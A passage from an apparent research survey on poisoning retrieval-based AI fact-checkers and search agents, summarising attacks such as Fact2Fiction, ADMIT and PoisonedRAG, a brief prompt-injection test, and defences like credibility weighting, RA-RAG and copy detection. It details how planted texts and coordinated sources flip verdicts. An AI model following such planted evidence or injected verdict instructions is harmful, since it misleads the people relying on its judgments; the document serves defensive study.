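| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

The last column shows roughly how often models followed the planted article, since the article appeared in the results of every adversarial run. It may be somewhat too high, because a confused model could also have given a different wrong answer. The checker recorded which answers matched a known false claim, but the paper reports only accuracy.

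The models searched only slightly more when they met the false article. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without it and 6.61 with it, counting both searches and articles opened. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. In the example about the fine, at least four articles gave the true figure of $2.5 million, and the planted one gave $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and gave the false figure with 90 percent confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million, so more searching alone would not have fixed the error.

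Shah and Ozgur write that they avoided special instructions about judging sources, but the prompt they print tells the model to be skeptical, warns that articles may contain fabrications and asks it to compare several sources where possible. This general warning was evidently not enough.

People using the same search tool did far better, answering 98 percent of questions correctly without the planted article and 93 percent with it. This shows that the evidence was sufficient for a careful reader. The sample was only 50 questions from one world, so the 93 percent figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 82 to 97 percent, which is still far above GPT-5's 18 percent. People also received a stronger warning than the models did, to treat every source as potentially unreliable, and they saw each question both with and without the planted article.

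The experiment's most important limit is that it always put the planted article first. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust whatever comes first, but they never placed the same article fifth or tenth, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its wording. The wording was persuasive. In the example, the planted article presents the true figure as a common mistake taken from an earlier draft of the law. CorruptRAG uses much the same tactic, and it succeeded on most questions without control over the order of documents.

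The choice of models also limits the findings. The newest one tested was GPT-5, which current systems have overtaken, and two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right even without a planted article. Because the worlds were invented, the models also couldn't rely on memory, though an outcome judge seldom can anyway.

On the live web, an attacker would get this effect only as often as the planted page ranked first. If that happened in one run in ten, and the page had no effect at lower ranks, GPT-5 would lose about 7 percent of its correct answers instead of 72. The page could rank first much more often than that for a question like the bridge repair, and almost never for one about a national election. Liu and colleagues recorded which pages the tools cited but could not see where those pages had ranked, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a planted page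 would rank first.

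## How easily do planted documents flip an automated fact-checker?

Automated fact-checkers are the most studied retrieval-based judges. In two of the main studies, researchers planted five to eight short texts per claim directly in the corpus, reversing roughly 40 to 85 percent of verdicts.

A planted page succeeds against a question-answering system if the model repeats the page's false statement. A fact-checker instead starts from a claim and picks a verdict from a short list, usually "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and sometimes "conflicting evidence". Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* that a planted passage therefore has to push the checker towards one particular wrong verdict.

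Many fact-checkers also split a claim into parts and search for each one. To check whether the crew finished the bridge by 30 June, a system might ask who inspected the repair and whether any lanes were still closed in July. The planted report answers the first question, but a search on the second would probably find the council's notice.

A fact-checker gives a justification with its verdict so that people can see what it relied on, but an attacker can read the justification too.

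### Splitting the claim

In *FACT2FICTION*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked two systems that split claims. InFact writes a list of questions at the start and answers them in turn, while DEFAME plans its searches as it goes. A third system, Simple, searches once with the claim itself. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. Each claim has its own store of texts from Google searches, with an average of 823 texts per claim. For each system, the researchers kept only the claims it had correctly supported or refuted before the attack, which left between 265 and 274 claims per system.

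One claim was that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. PoisonedRAG, which targets the claim as a whole, would plant texts confirming that Connery wrote the letter. But a system that searches for where the story first appeared can find pages tracing it to Scoopertino, a satirical website, and still reach the right verdict.

The Fact2Fiction attack imitates the way the checker splits a claim into questions. It first submits the claim to the checker and reads the justification. A language model then breaks the claim into up to ten questions, chooses consistent false answers, and writes short texts giving those answers. Each text includes a search query that the checker might use for that question. The attack creates the most texts for the questions that mattered most in the justification.

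The table shows the share of verdicts that each attack reversed and, in brackets, the share it made wrong in any way. One percent of a store is about eight texts, and 8 percent is about 66.

| System | Planted share | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1% | 42.4% (63.4%) | 43.4% (68.3%) |
| DEFAME | 1% | 33.5% (47.6%) | 42.4% (55.8%) |
| InFact | 1% | 35.8% (53.6%) | 46.0% (65.3%) |
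| Simple | 8% | 57.4% (70.6%) | 65.7% (85.3%) |
| DEFAME | 8% | 42.4% (53.9%) | 63.6% (74.7%) |
| InFact | 8% | 45.3% (64.2%) | 59.9% (77.0%) |

Splitting the claim clearly reduced reversals by PoisonedRAG but gave almost no protection against Fact2Fiction, which reversed about as many verdicts on DEFAME and InFact as on Simple. Planted documents had to make up 16 percent of the store for PoisonedRAG to match what Fact2Fiction achieved with 2 percent on DEFAME and 1 percent on InFact.

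When planted texts made up 1 percent of the store, they accounted for 25 percent of what InFact retrieved and 65 percent of what DEFAME retrieved. Yet Fact2Fiction reversed slightly more of InFact's verdicts than DEFAME's.

The attacks' effect may be somewhat smaller than the table shows. A crude attack, which planted only the claim or a statement that it was false, reversed 15 to 20 percent of verdicts on DEFAME and InFact, however many copies it planted. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary, so some of these verdicts might have changed without any attack.

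### What does a published justification give away?

Fact2Fiction uses the justification to decide what the planted texts should contradict and how many to write for each question. He et al. removed these uses one at a time when planted texts made up 1 percent of the store.

| Version of the attack | DEFAME verdicts reversed | InFact verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 42.4% | 46.0% |
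| False answers chosen without the justification | 40.9% | 43.4% |
| Texts spread evenly over the questions | 34.6% | 33.6% |

The justification helped mainly by showing where to concentrate a small number of planted texts, which added 7.8 points on DEFAME and 12.4 on InFact. With 8 percent planted, it added only 3 or 4 points, because there were enough texts for every question.

These figures may overstate the harm of publishing justifications, because the comparison is with an attacker who treats every question as equally important. An attacker who had never seen a justification could still guess that the date of the bridge's final inspection matters more than who paid for the work. But no version of the attack dropped both uses at once, so the combined benefit could be larger than either figure.

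The attack also only works if the checker rules on the same claim twice, because the attacker reads the first justification and then plants texts before the second ruling. A judge that settles a bet once and publishes its reasons only afterwards doesn't give the attacker this opportunity.

### Persuading a checker that also reads honest evidence

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who gets no feedback from the fact-checker and can't see its corpus, its retriever or the model that gives the verdict. The attacker knows the claim, can search the web, and can add a few passages to the corpus.

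ADMIT makes up for the missing feedback by testing its passages on a stand-in fact-checker. It first collects honest web evidence against the verdict the attacker wants. One language model then writes a passage, and a second judges the claim from that passage and three pieces of the honest evidence. If the second model doesn't return the attacker's verdict, the first tries again, up to 50 times. For the false claim that Amsterdam is not the Dutch capital, flat denials failed. The passage that worked accepted Amsterdam's constitutional status but described The Hague as the capital in practice.

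The researchers took 100 claims from each of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, health, science and climate change. GPT-4o had judged all of them correctly from honest passages. ADMIT tested its passages only against GPT-4o while developing them, and the researchers then tried them on 11 models. With five planted passages per claim, the attack's average success rate was 86 percent when the models read five passages and 75 percent when they read ten, of which at least half were honest. The next table shows results for three of the models reading ten passages, averaged over the four benchmarks.

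| Model | PoisonedRAG, one planted | ADMIT, one planted | PoisonedRAG, five planted | ADMIT, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 53% | 59% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 57% | 68% |
| o1-mini | 41% | 48% | 50% | 63% |

The retriever returned at least 99 percent of the planted passages from both attacks, so ADMIT's advantage came from how persuasive its passages were. The figures for Llama and o1-mini may include claims that those models would have got wrong even without planted passages, because the researchers screened the claims only with GPT-4o.

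The attack's success also depended on how much information the checker had beforehand. Wu and colleagues sorted a separate set of general-knowledge claims by the verdicts GPT-4o gave, once from memory and once from honest passages. ADMIT succeeded 52 percent of the time when both verdicts were correct, and 98 percent of the time when both were "not enough information". A claim about a small bridge is more like the claims in the second group.

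Some models resisted the planted evidence. Three models checked the false claim that the sea level at Tuvalu isn't rising, and all three read the same planted passage about a leaked ministry report. Llama 3.3 70B accepted it, while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report but followed the honest evidence. In another case, o1-mini gave the attacker's verdict, but its justification agreed with the honest evidence and rejected the planted passage. Anyone who read that justification could have caught the error, which is a reason to keep publishing justifications.

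### How does accuracy fall as the planted share rises?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave each checker exactly three documents per claim and replaced none, one, two or all of them with planted ones. The benchmark has 638 claims and six possible verdicts, namely "uncertain" and five steps from "true" to "false". The researchers compared four ways of reaching a verdict:

- Direct reads the documents and rules in one step.
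- RAFTS writes arguments for and against the claim, then judges between them.
- SAFE splits the claim into single facts and checks each one.
- STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages before ruling.

The table shows the share of exactly correct verdicts, averaged over three kinds of planted falsehood. The first figure in each cell is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the second is for GPT-5.4.

| Method | None planted | One of three | Two of three | All three |
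|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 53% / 50% | 42% / 41% | 35% / 30% | 12% / 10% |
| RAFTS | 50% / 52% | 38% / 17% | 32% / 15% | 19% / 13% |
| SAFE | 46% / 49% | 28% / 24% | 20% / 18% | 5% / 5% |
| STEEL | 53% / 54% | 36% / 38% | 30% / 26% | 16% / 9% |

Direct, the simplest method, lost the least accuracy while at least one honest document remained, although RAFTS nearly matched it on DeepSeek. RAFTS lost the least when all three documents were false. The most damaging falsehoods on average were real documents with a few key facts changed, such as a date or a quantity.

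This ranking changes if near misses earn partial credit. If $o$ numbers the five verdicts from "false" (0) to "true" (4), $y$ is the correct verdict and $\hat{y}$ is the checker's, the partial score is

$$s(y,\hat{y}) = 1 - \frac{|o(y)-o(\hat{y})|}{4}.$$

By this measure, RAFTS did best on both models when two of the three documents were planted, scoring 67 and 63 percent, compared with 59 and 53 percent for Direct. With one planted document, RAFTS's accuracy on GPT-5.4 fell by 35 points, but its partial score fell by only 17. Many of its new errors were therefore probably partial shifts, such as from "false" to "half true", rather than full reversals.

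The systems ranked differently under prompt injection. When two of the three documents contained instructions to give a particular verdict, STEEL was still right 49 percent of the time on DeepSeek and 53 percent on GPT-5.4, while Direct was right 7.5 percent of the time on GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to STEEL's stages, which separate the final decision from the raw documents.

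SAFE lost accuracy quickly even though it splits claims, but splitting couldn't lead to new evidence in this test because every method had the same three documents. In the Connery example, the protection came from pages that only the extra questions turned up. Splitting a claim seems to help when it leads the checker to evidence the attacker didn't plan for.

### A blocked verdict is different from a reversed one

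A checker that reads the planted bridge report and answers "not enough information" is wrong, but it hasn't given the verdict the attacker wanted. When planted documents made up 1 percent of the store, Fact2Fiction caused this kind of error, which includes verdicts of "conflicting evidence", on 13 percent of claims for DEFAME and 19 percent for InFact.

Such errors were rarer in the one ADMIT test that reports them separately, where GPT-4o read five passages on general-knowledge claims. Counting "not enough information" as a success raised ADMIT's success rate from 43 to 47 percent with one planted passage, and from 81 to 91 percent with five. Wu and colleagues count these answers as failures for the attacker and note that abstaining may be reasonable when the evidence conflicts. GPE's scores can't separate the two kinds of error, because a wrong answer of "uncertain" scores zero, the same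 as calling a true claim false.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that model judges give undecided verdicts less often than their instructions allow. Designers can enforce these verdicts in code. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a program that accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model's reply passes several rules, and otherwise records "not enough information". Under one rule, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence" whenever the model finds passages on both sides. This should make it harder for planted documents to reverse a verdict, but it could also let a single planted passage block a correct one.

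Whether a blocked verdict helps the attacker depends on what happens when the judge gives no ruling. A contractor who owes a penalty only if the judge rules "not finished" would avoid the penalty, but someone who has bet on "finished" needs a ruling of "finished".

Abstentions can also distort a vote. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each of ten passages separately and took the most common verdict, ADMIT's success rate rose by 21 points on average. A genuine passage often gives only part of the evidence, so GPT-4o may answer "not enough information" when it reads that passage alone, but every ADMIT passage is written to settle the claim.

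### Do stronger models, more reasoning or more searches help?

DEFAME was harder to flip when it ran on a stronger model. With 1 percent of the store planted, Fact2Fiction reversed 42 percent of DEFAME's verdicts on GPT-4o-mini, but only 24 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 26 percent on DeepSeek-V3. With 8 percent planted, the rate for both stronger models rose to about 46 percent. A stronger model also helped the attacker. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the planted texts and DEFAME stayed on GPT-4o-mini, reversals at the 1 percent level rose to 51 percent.

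Results for newer models come from a different task. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted pages about invented brands among 72,039 real pages, then asked ten models for product recommendations. They measured how often a model endorsed an invented brand after seeing a planted page, which is close to a following rate. A model's general ability was evidently a poor guide to its resistance. When the planted pages included fake certificates, ratings and reports, the endorsement rate was 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 47 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 32 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model.

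In the same study, turning on reasoning with an ordinary prompt lowered the rate from 48 to 38 percent for Kimi-K3 and from 50 to 34 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. But *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) found two other open models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, less vulnerable with reasoning off. Reasoning may only help a model that is good enough to detect what is wrong with a page. In the ADMIT results, the reasoning model o1-mini resisted five planted passages slightly better than GPT-4o, but a single passage less well.

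Evidence on whether extra searching helps also conflicts. Wu and colleagues tested an agent that writes its own queries and can search repeatedly. The ADMIT attack succeeded against it on 88 to 94 percent of claims, a higher rate than against GPT-4o with one search on three of the four benchmarks. In Bi and colleagues' tests, two models endorsed invented brands less often when they could search in several steps than when they read a single batch of results, but they were not reliably better at explaining what was wrong with the planted pages.

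What a model searches for probably matters more than how much it searches. After seeing a planted page, the ten models looked for and opened independent evidence about the brand in only about 2 percent of runs, or 17 percent when the prompt warned them about manipulation. *ElementCheck* (2026) found that even without an attacker, giving GPT-4o-mini more evidence didn't reliably improve its fact-checking, but a second round of verification did.

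### How realistic are these attacks?

Fact2Fiction, ADMIT and GPE don't test whether an attacker could get a text into the corpus. GPE also skips retrieval, so it measures only how checkers respond to the texts they are given. Fact2Fiction's 1 percent is a share of stores that hold only texts Google searches returned for the claim. To match it on the open web, an attacker would need to get about eight pages into those results. ADMIT assumes the attacker has less knowledge than in Fact2Fiction, and its attack can work with one passage.

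Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DECEIVE-AFC* that outsiders seldom have this kind of control over evidence on the open web. Their attack rewords the claim instead, for example by replacing a familiar name with an indirect description. This lowers a web-searching checker's accuracy from 78.7 to 53.7 percent. The attack works only if the attacker writes the text to be checked, so a bettor couldn't use it on a question that the market has already published.

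Their objection is more convincing for well-covered claims than for obscure topics, where it seems too strong. In field tests by Liu, Hong and colleagues, AI search tools quickly picked up posts about invented concepts. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) also describes a study by Mochizuki and colleagues in which AI answers about politics in Japan and the United States often cited sources where outsiders could easily add content.

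The attacks may also look stronger than they are because the planted texts didn't need a source. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real fact-checkers can judge a document's credibility by its publisher and date, while ADMIT tests only the wording.

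## Does weighting sources by credibility protect the judge?

A judge could make attacks harder by weighting each source by credibility, so that a council notice counts for more than an anonymous report. This helps in tests where the weights are accurate and the bad sources act separately. It fails when an attacker can impersonate a trusted source or make one author look like several.

A system can weight sources by credibility in the retriever's ranking, in the text the model reads, in the model's internal attention, or in a vote among the sources.

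### Weights in the ranking

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a prior, a number fixed in advance for its type of source:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d) = \mathrm{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s_d).$$

The prior $\lambda$ is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The researchers set these values by judgement. Their system fetches the 15 most similar documents and keeps the five with the best new scores, so a good source that ranks sixteenth on similarity is excluded regardless of its prior.

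One test of credibility weighting used ten medical questions and a collection of 120 documents, ten of them planted. Weighting raised the share of relevant documents in the top five results from 48 to 72 percent. But planted documents still took 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16, and on two questions their number rose. This was an easy test for the defence, because every planted document carried a label marking it as AI-generated or as coming from an ordinary user.

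### Telling the model about its sources

The second option is to leave the ranking alone and write the credibility next to each document. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a "high", "medium" or "low" label in front of each one. One of their tests used 480 multiple-choice news questions, with fake articles that language models had written to support a wrong option. When three quarters of the articles were fake, Mistral 7B chose the right option 20.4 percent of the time without labels, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and 31.5 percent with them. After the researchers trained it to use such labels, it chose correctly 61.3 percent of the time.

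Without training, the labels raised ChatGPT's score from 23.1 to 40.8 percent, but three other small models gained 5 points or less. So an operator can't assume that a model will act on a credibility label in its prompt.

The labels in this test were also always right about which articles were fake. In a separate test on questions that require several facts, the researchers compared perfect labels with labels based on the retriever's relevance scores. Perfect labels raised one trained model's accuracy from 34.0 to 62.6 percent, so much of the benefit depends on accurate labels.

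*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of real publishers from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Its dataset, CONFACT, includes 611 claims for which Google returned some pages that GPT-4 classified as supporting the claim and others that it classified as opposing it. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. The BBC reported Pogba's denial, while Mehr News, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates as untrustworthy, reported the claim.

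The researchers tried the ratings at three stages. The table shows the share of claims that each model judged correctly when it answered without reasoning first.

| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove low-rated publishers | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Add the rating to the ranking score | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Show the publisher's background beside each passage | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

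Weighting the ranking by source credibility made all three models worse. Ge and colleagues point out that a highly credible publisher may not have the page with the relevant evidence. A written background about a source may have helped because it keeps details that a single score loses.

The gains are small, though. Of the 611 claims, 486 were false, so a checker that always answered "false" would score 79.5 percent. Ge and colleagues also report a 10-point gain for Llama on F1, which here weights true and false claims equally, but the gain was at most about 3 points when the prompt style stayed the same. Background information also made little difference to four researchers who checked some of the claims by hand. They were right 49.5 percent of the time without it and 50.3 percent with it.

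CONFACT contains genuine misinformation but no attacker who was trying to beat the ratings.

### Changing what the model attends to

As a language model writes, components called attention heads decide how much it draws on each earlier token. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, reduce this attention for less credible documents. If $A_{kj}$ is the attention that position $k$ pays to token $j$, the new value is

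$$A^*_{kj} = \frac{A_{kj}\,\bar{s}_j}{\sum_m A_{km}\,\bar{s}_m}, \qquad \bar{s}_j = \frac{s_d - s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}},$$

where $s_d$ is the credibility score of the document that contains token $j$. Tokens outside the documents, such as those in the question, keep a factor of 1. CrAM changes only the heads that contribute most to wrong answers, which it finds by adjusting one head at a time on 100 practice questions.

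Llama 3 8B correctly answered 33.1 percent of questions from one dataset when given four Wikipedia passages. Adding one false article cut this to 16.0 percent. CrAM raised accuracy to 36.9 percent with perfect credibility scores and to 30.7 percent with scores from GPT-3.5. Deleting the documents that GPT-3.5 scored low raised it to 26.6 percent. CrAM with perfect scores probably beat the 33.1 percent scored without a false article because some of the false articles named the right answer to deny it.

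GPT-3.5 both wrote and scored the false articles, and they weren't designed to score well, whereas an attacker's would be. CrAM's scaling also magnifies small scoring errors, since the lowest-scored document always gets a factor of 0, however close the scores are. If the context held only the planted bridge report, scored 8, and the council notice, scored 7, the chosen heads would give the notice no weight. The operator also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its judge from an AI provider usually lacks.

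### How much should a source count in a vote?

The fourth option is to get an answer from each source separately and take a weighted vote. Here, probability theory gives the right weight for each source.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely in advance. Source $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whichever answer is true, and the sources make their mistakes independently. If the sources in set $Y$ say "yes" and those in set $N$ say "no", Bayes' rule gives the odds of "yes" as

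$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \prod_{i\in Y}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{j\in N}\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}.$$

Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums. Each source then adds its weight to the side it supports, and that weight is

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

A source that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 65 percent of the time gets 0.62, and one that is right half the time gets zero. A source that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because its answer is evidence for the other one.

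In the bridge case, three documents say or imply that the crew finished on time, and the council notice says otherwise. If the notice is the 90 percent source and each of the others is right 65 percent of the time, the three have a combined weight of 1.86, against 2.20 for the notice. That gives the notice a 58 percent chance of being right. If the attacker plants a second report, the weight for "finished" rises to 2.48 and exceeds the notice's.

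This arithmetic treats the four documents as independent. If one author wrote all four, the last three add no information and the group should count once, for 0.62. The notice then has an 83 percent chance of being right.

### Learning the weights from agreement

Somebody still has to find out how often each source is right. Checking by hand is slow, so Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate it from how often the sources agree. Their method, RA-RAG, works like this before the system goes into use:

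1. Write a set of factual check questions and have a model answer each one from each source's documents alone. If the documents don't support the answer, replace it with "I don't know". Start every source with a weight of 1.
2. Guess the true answer to each question by weighted vote, treating different wordings of the same answer as one.
3. Score each source by agreement: $\hat{w}_i$ is the share of its answers that match the guesses, leaving out "I don't know".
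4. Set the source's new weight to $v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$, where $N$ is the number of sources. Go back to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

When a real question arrives, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with an answer, then takes a weighted vote.

The weight in step 4 is a simpler substitute for the logarithm. With $L$ possible answers and all wrong answers equally likely, the exact weight is $\ln\big((L-1)p/(1-p)\big)$. This is zero for a source that guesses at random, and near that point it is roughly proportional to $Lp-1$. RA-RAG uses the number of sources for $L$, because nine sources can give at most nine different answers. This is a poor fit for a yes-or-no verdict, which has only two possible answers. With nine sources, a 90 percent source would get a weight of 7.1 and a 65 percent source 4.85, so two 65 percent sources would outvote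 the 90 percent source, whereas it would take four with the logarithm. A judge that rules "finished" or "not finished" should therefore use the logarithm.

RA-RAG did well in a test with nine artificial sources, each with documents on about 60 percent of the questions. Good sources were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions.

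| Bad sources out of nine | All documents pooled | Equal votes | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

With seven bad sources and two good ones, RA-RAG did as well as a vote that used the true reliabilities. The two good sources could beat the seven bad ones because each bad source's falsehoods came at random from nine wrong answers, so the bad sources seldom agreed with each other, while the good ones usually did.

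An attacker would coordinate the planted sources. Suppose two of five sources are always right and the other three repeat the same author's lies on every check question. The lies win the first vote three to two. Step 3 then gives the three false sources a score of 1 and the two accurate sources a score of 0, so their new weights are 4 and −1. In the next round the lies get 12 votes and the truth gets −2, and every later round gives the same result. If the three false sources had each given a different lie, the accurate sources would have won every vote and received the weights of 4. Hwang and colleagues didn't test coordinated sources, so their results provide little evidence about planted documents from a single attacker.

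They did test the method on real sources, using Google News to check claims by two politicians and posts by a breaking-news account on X. It estimated the politicians' reliabilities at 17.5 and 53.9 percent, compared with 16.5 and 60.6 percent according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It estimated the X account's reliability at 66.0 percent, when the true figure was 73.8 percent. The system judged the account's individual posts less accurately than the politicians' claims because few other outlets had covered such recent events. An outcome judge would often face the same lack of coverage.

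### Counting authors instead of pages

RA-RAG's loop extends a method that Li and Yu published in 2014 for combining answers from crowd workers. It also builds on older database research on truth discovery, the problem of inferring both the facts and the reliability of the sources from conflicting records. *CrEst* (2025), a related method, scores each document in a model's context by how similar it is to the others, so copies of the same document could also get high scores.

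Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) proposed an early truth-discovery method for this problem, called DEPEN, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. As *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes it, DEPEN estimates how likely each pair of sources is to be dependent and reduces the vote of any source that appears to copy another.

The main clue is a shared mistake. Two honest sources will often agree on the truth, because there is only one truth to find, but they are unlikely to make the same error by chance. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) turns this into a calculation. Suppose two sources have accuracies $A$ and $A'$, the value they share is true with probability $P$, there are $n$ possible false values, and a copier copies any given item with probability $c$. Sharing the value is more likely under copying than under independence by a factor of

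$$R = (1-c) + c\,\frac{PA+(1-P)(1-A)}{PAA' + (1-P)(1-A)(1-A')/n}.$$

In the paper's example, both sources are right 20 percent of the time, the shared value has a 1 percent chance of being true, $n$ is 50 and $c$ is 0.8. The logarithm of $R$ is 3.89, so the agreement is about 49 times as likely if one source copies the other.

For a yes-or-no question, $n$ is 1. With everything else the same, $R$ drops to 1.2, so agreement on one wrong verdict is almost no evidence of copying. To detect that one person wrote two reports on the bridge, a judge would have to compare their details. If both reports give the same wrong name for the engineer, for instance, that is much stronger evidence than if both say "finished".

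Working out who copied whom requires knowing which values are false, and identifying the false values requires knowing who copied whom. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) illustrates this circularity with five sources, three of which share the same false values. Anyone who knew the true values would immediately suspect those three of copying, but a simple vote would accept their version. The usual solution is to re-estimate the copying, the true values and the sources' accuracy together in repeated rounds. This can still settle on false values if the copies dominate at the start and nothing in the details reveals the copying.

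*Data Fusion* (2015) counts two sources as dependent if they got the same material from a third, directly or through others. Ten sites that rewrite one press release are therefore dependent, whether or not anyone involved is dishonest. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) warns that shared mistakes reveal only some of these relationships, and mentions work that instead used records of who follows and reposts whom on Twitter. Shared ownership or nearly simultaneous publication might similarly reveal dependence among planted web pages.

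Better credibility scores can't replace this step, because under the logarithmic rule, ten copies of a source that is right 65 percent of the time outweigh a single source that is right 99.7 percent of the time. A language model can also write ten versions that differ in wording and minor details, which removes most of the shared mistakes that the older methods depend on.

### Forged names and verified ones

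All of these weights depend on knowing where each document came from. Suppose the planted bridge report has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and the council notice has 0.5. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's system, the report would score 0.28 as an unknown source (with a prior of 0.35), below the notice's 0.45. If the attacker labels the report as established news, it scores 0.60 and ranks above the notice. The researchers also tested planted documents with falsely elevated labels and found them harder to suppress. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested a list of approved publishers, which kept planted articles out until the attacker forged the publishers' names.

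A judge can verify the source's name instead of relying on the name shown on the page. It can fetch the story from the newspaper's own site or look for a digital signature. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity that attaches to a file a signed record of its origin and edits. Software checks that a hash (a fingerprint computed from the content) matches the file and that the signer's certificate traces back to a trusted authority. Forging such a record without the signer's key is practically impossible.

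Anyone can remove the record, though, so an unsigned page might be planted or might have lost its signature. A judge could give a page its publisher's weight only if it can verify the page, and treat all other pages as unknown. That would stop the attacker from using the local paper's name, but it would also discount genuine pages that nobody signed.

Operators of private collections have a simpler option, which is to accept only approved documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a thesis on UK building regulations, tested a filter that withheld text from any document not on a list of approved documents and their hashes. Without defences, planted text changed the answers to 33 of 150 questions. The filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, but it covered only one of the routes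 by which text reached the model. The system also built a graph of facts from its documents, and the descriptions in that graph kept no record of their sources. Planted text still reached the model through the graph. So did the wording of a genuine amendment that was missing from the list, for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured.

There is little research on this kind of protection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found only four works mainly about guarding a system's stored documents or tracing errors back to them.

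### When a trusted site is wrong

Verifying the source would not have helped with the Myrnohrad map, which really did come from the institute's website. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) observes that a signature on a security report proves who submitted it, not whether it is true. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) argues that perfect signatures from a corrupt institution are more dangerous than weak signatures from an honest one, because they give false assurance.

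That paper also describes a partial remedy, a public log of signed statements that an institution can add to but not delete from. Such a log would have kept a record of both the map's false advance and its removal. A judge can get some of this benefit by reading a page twice, a day apart, before ruling. This would have caught the Myrnohrad edit, but a patient attacker could leave an edit in place for longer. A log also records that a statement changed without establishing which version was correct.

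The weight should also allow for the chance of tampering. A site that is right 99 percent of the time would normally get a weight of 4.60. If there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody has altered the page to give the wrong answer to this question, the chance that the page is right falls to 89 percent and the weight should fall to 2.10. Tampering is more likely when a lot of money depends on one page, so a source's ordinary record can be misleading in those cases.

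On sites that let anyone post, such as Reddit or a blogging platform, a single weight for the whole site would give a new account the same standing as a long-established one. RA-RAG can treat each account as a separate source, which fixes this for accounts with a history, but a new account would start with no record.

### Earning trust in order to lie

An attacker can build a good record before planting a lie. Suppose a website publishes 200 checkable stories and gets 199 right. The logarithmic rule gives it a weight of 5.29, enough for one lie to outweigh eight independent sources that are each right 65 percent of the time. Building the record would take little effort, because the site can republish football scores and weather reports, which are easy to get right. RA-RAG sets its weights in advance and needs periodic updates, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked account could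 spread a lot of false material before the weights are updated. They suggest continuous updating, which would limit the damage over many verdicts but wouldn't protect the first one, which may be the only one the attacker cares about.

A limit on the weights would help with the first verdict. If no source can have a weight above 2.20, four independent weak sources can together outweigh one with a perfect record. But the judge would then give too little weight to sources that really are excellent. The judge could also keep a separate record of each source's accuracy on each subject, so that being right about football scores would not increase a source's weight on road repairs.

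Copy detection is another check. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* suggests comparing a source's accuracy on material it shares with others against its accuracy on the rest. A large difference is a sign that the source copies part of its content. A site that republishes true stories and adds its own lies would show this pattern after several lies, though not after one. A stricter rule would give a site credit only for true stories it published first. That takes real reporting, so the preparation would be much more work.

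### Honest sources that nobody has rated

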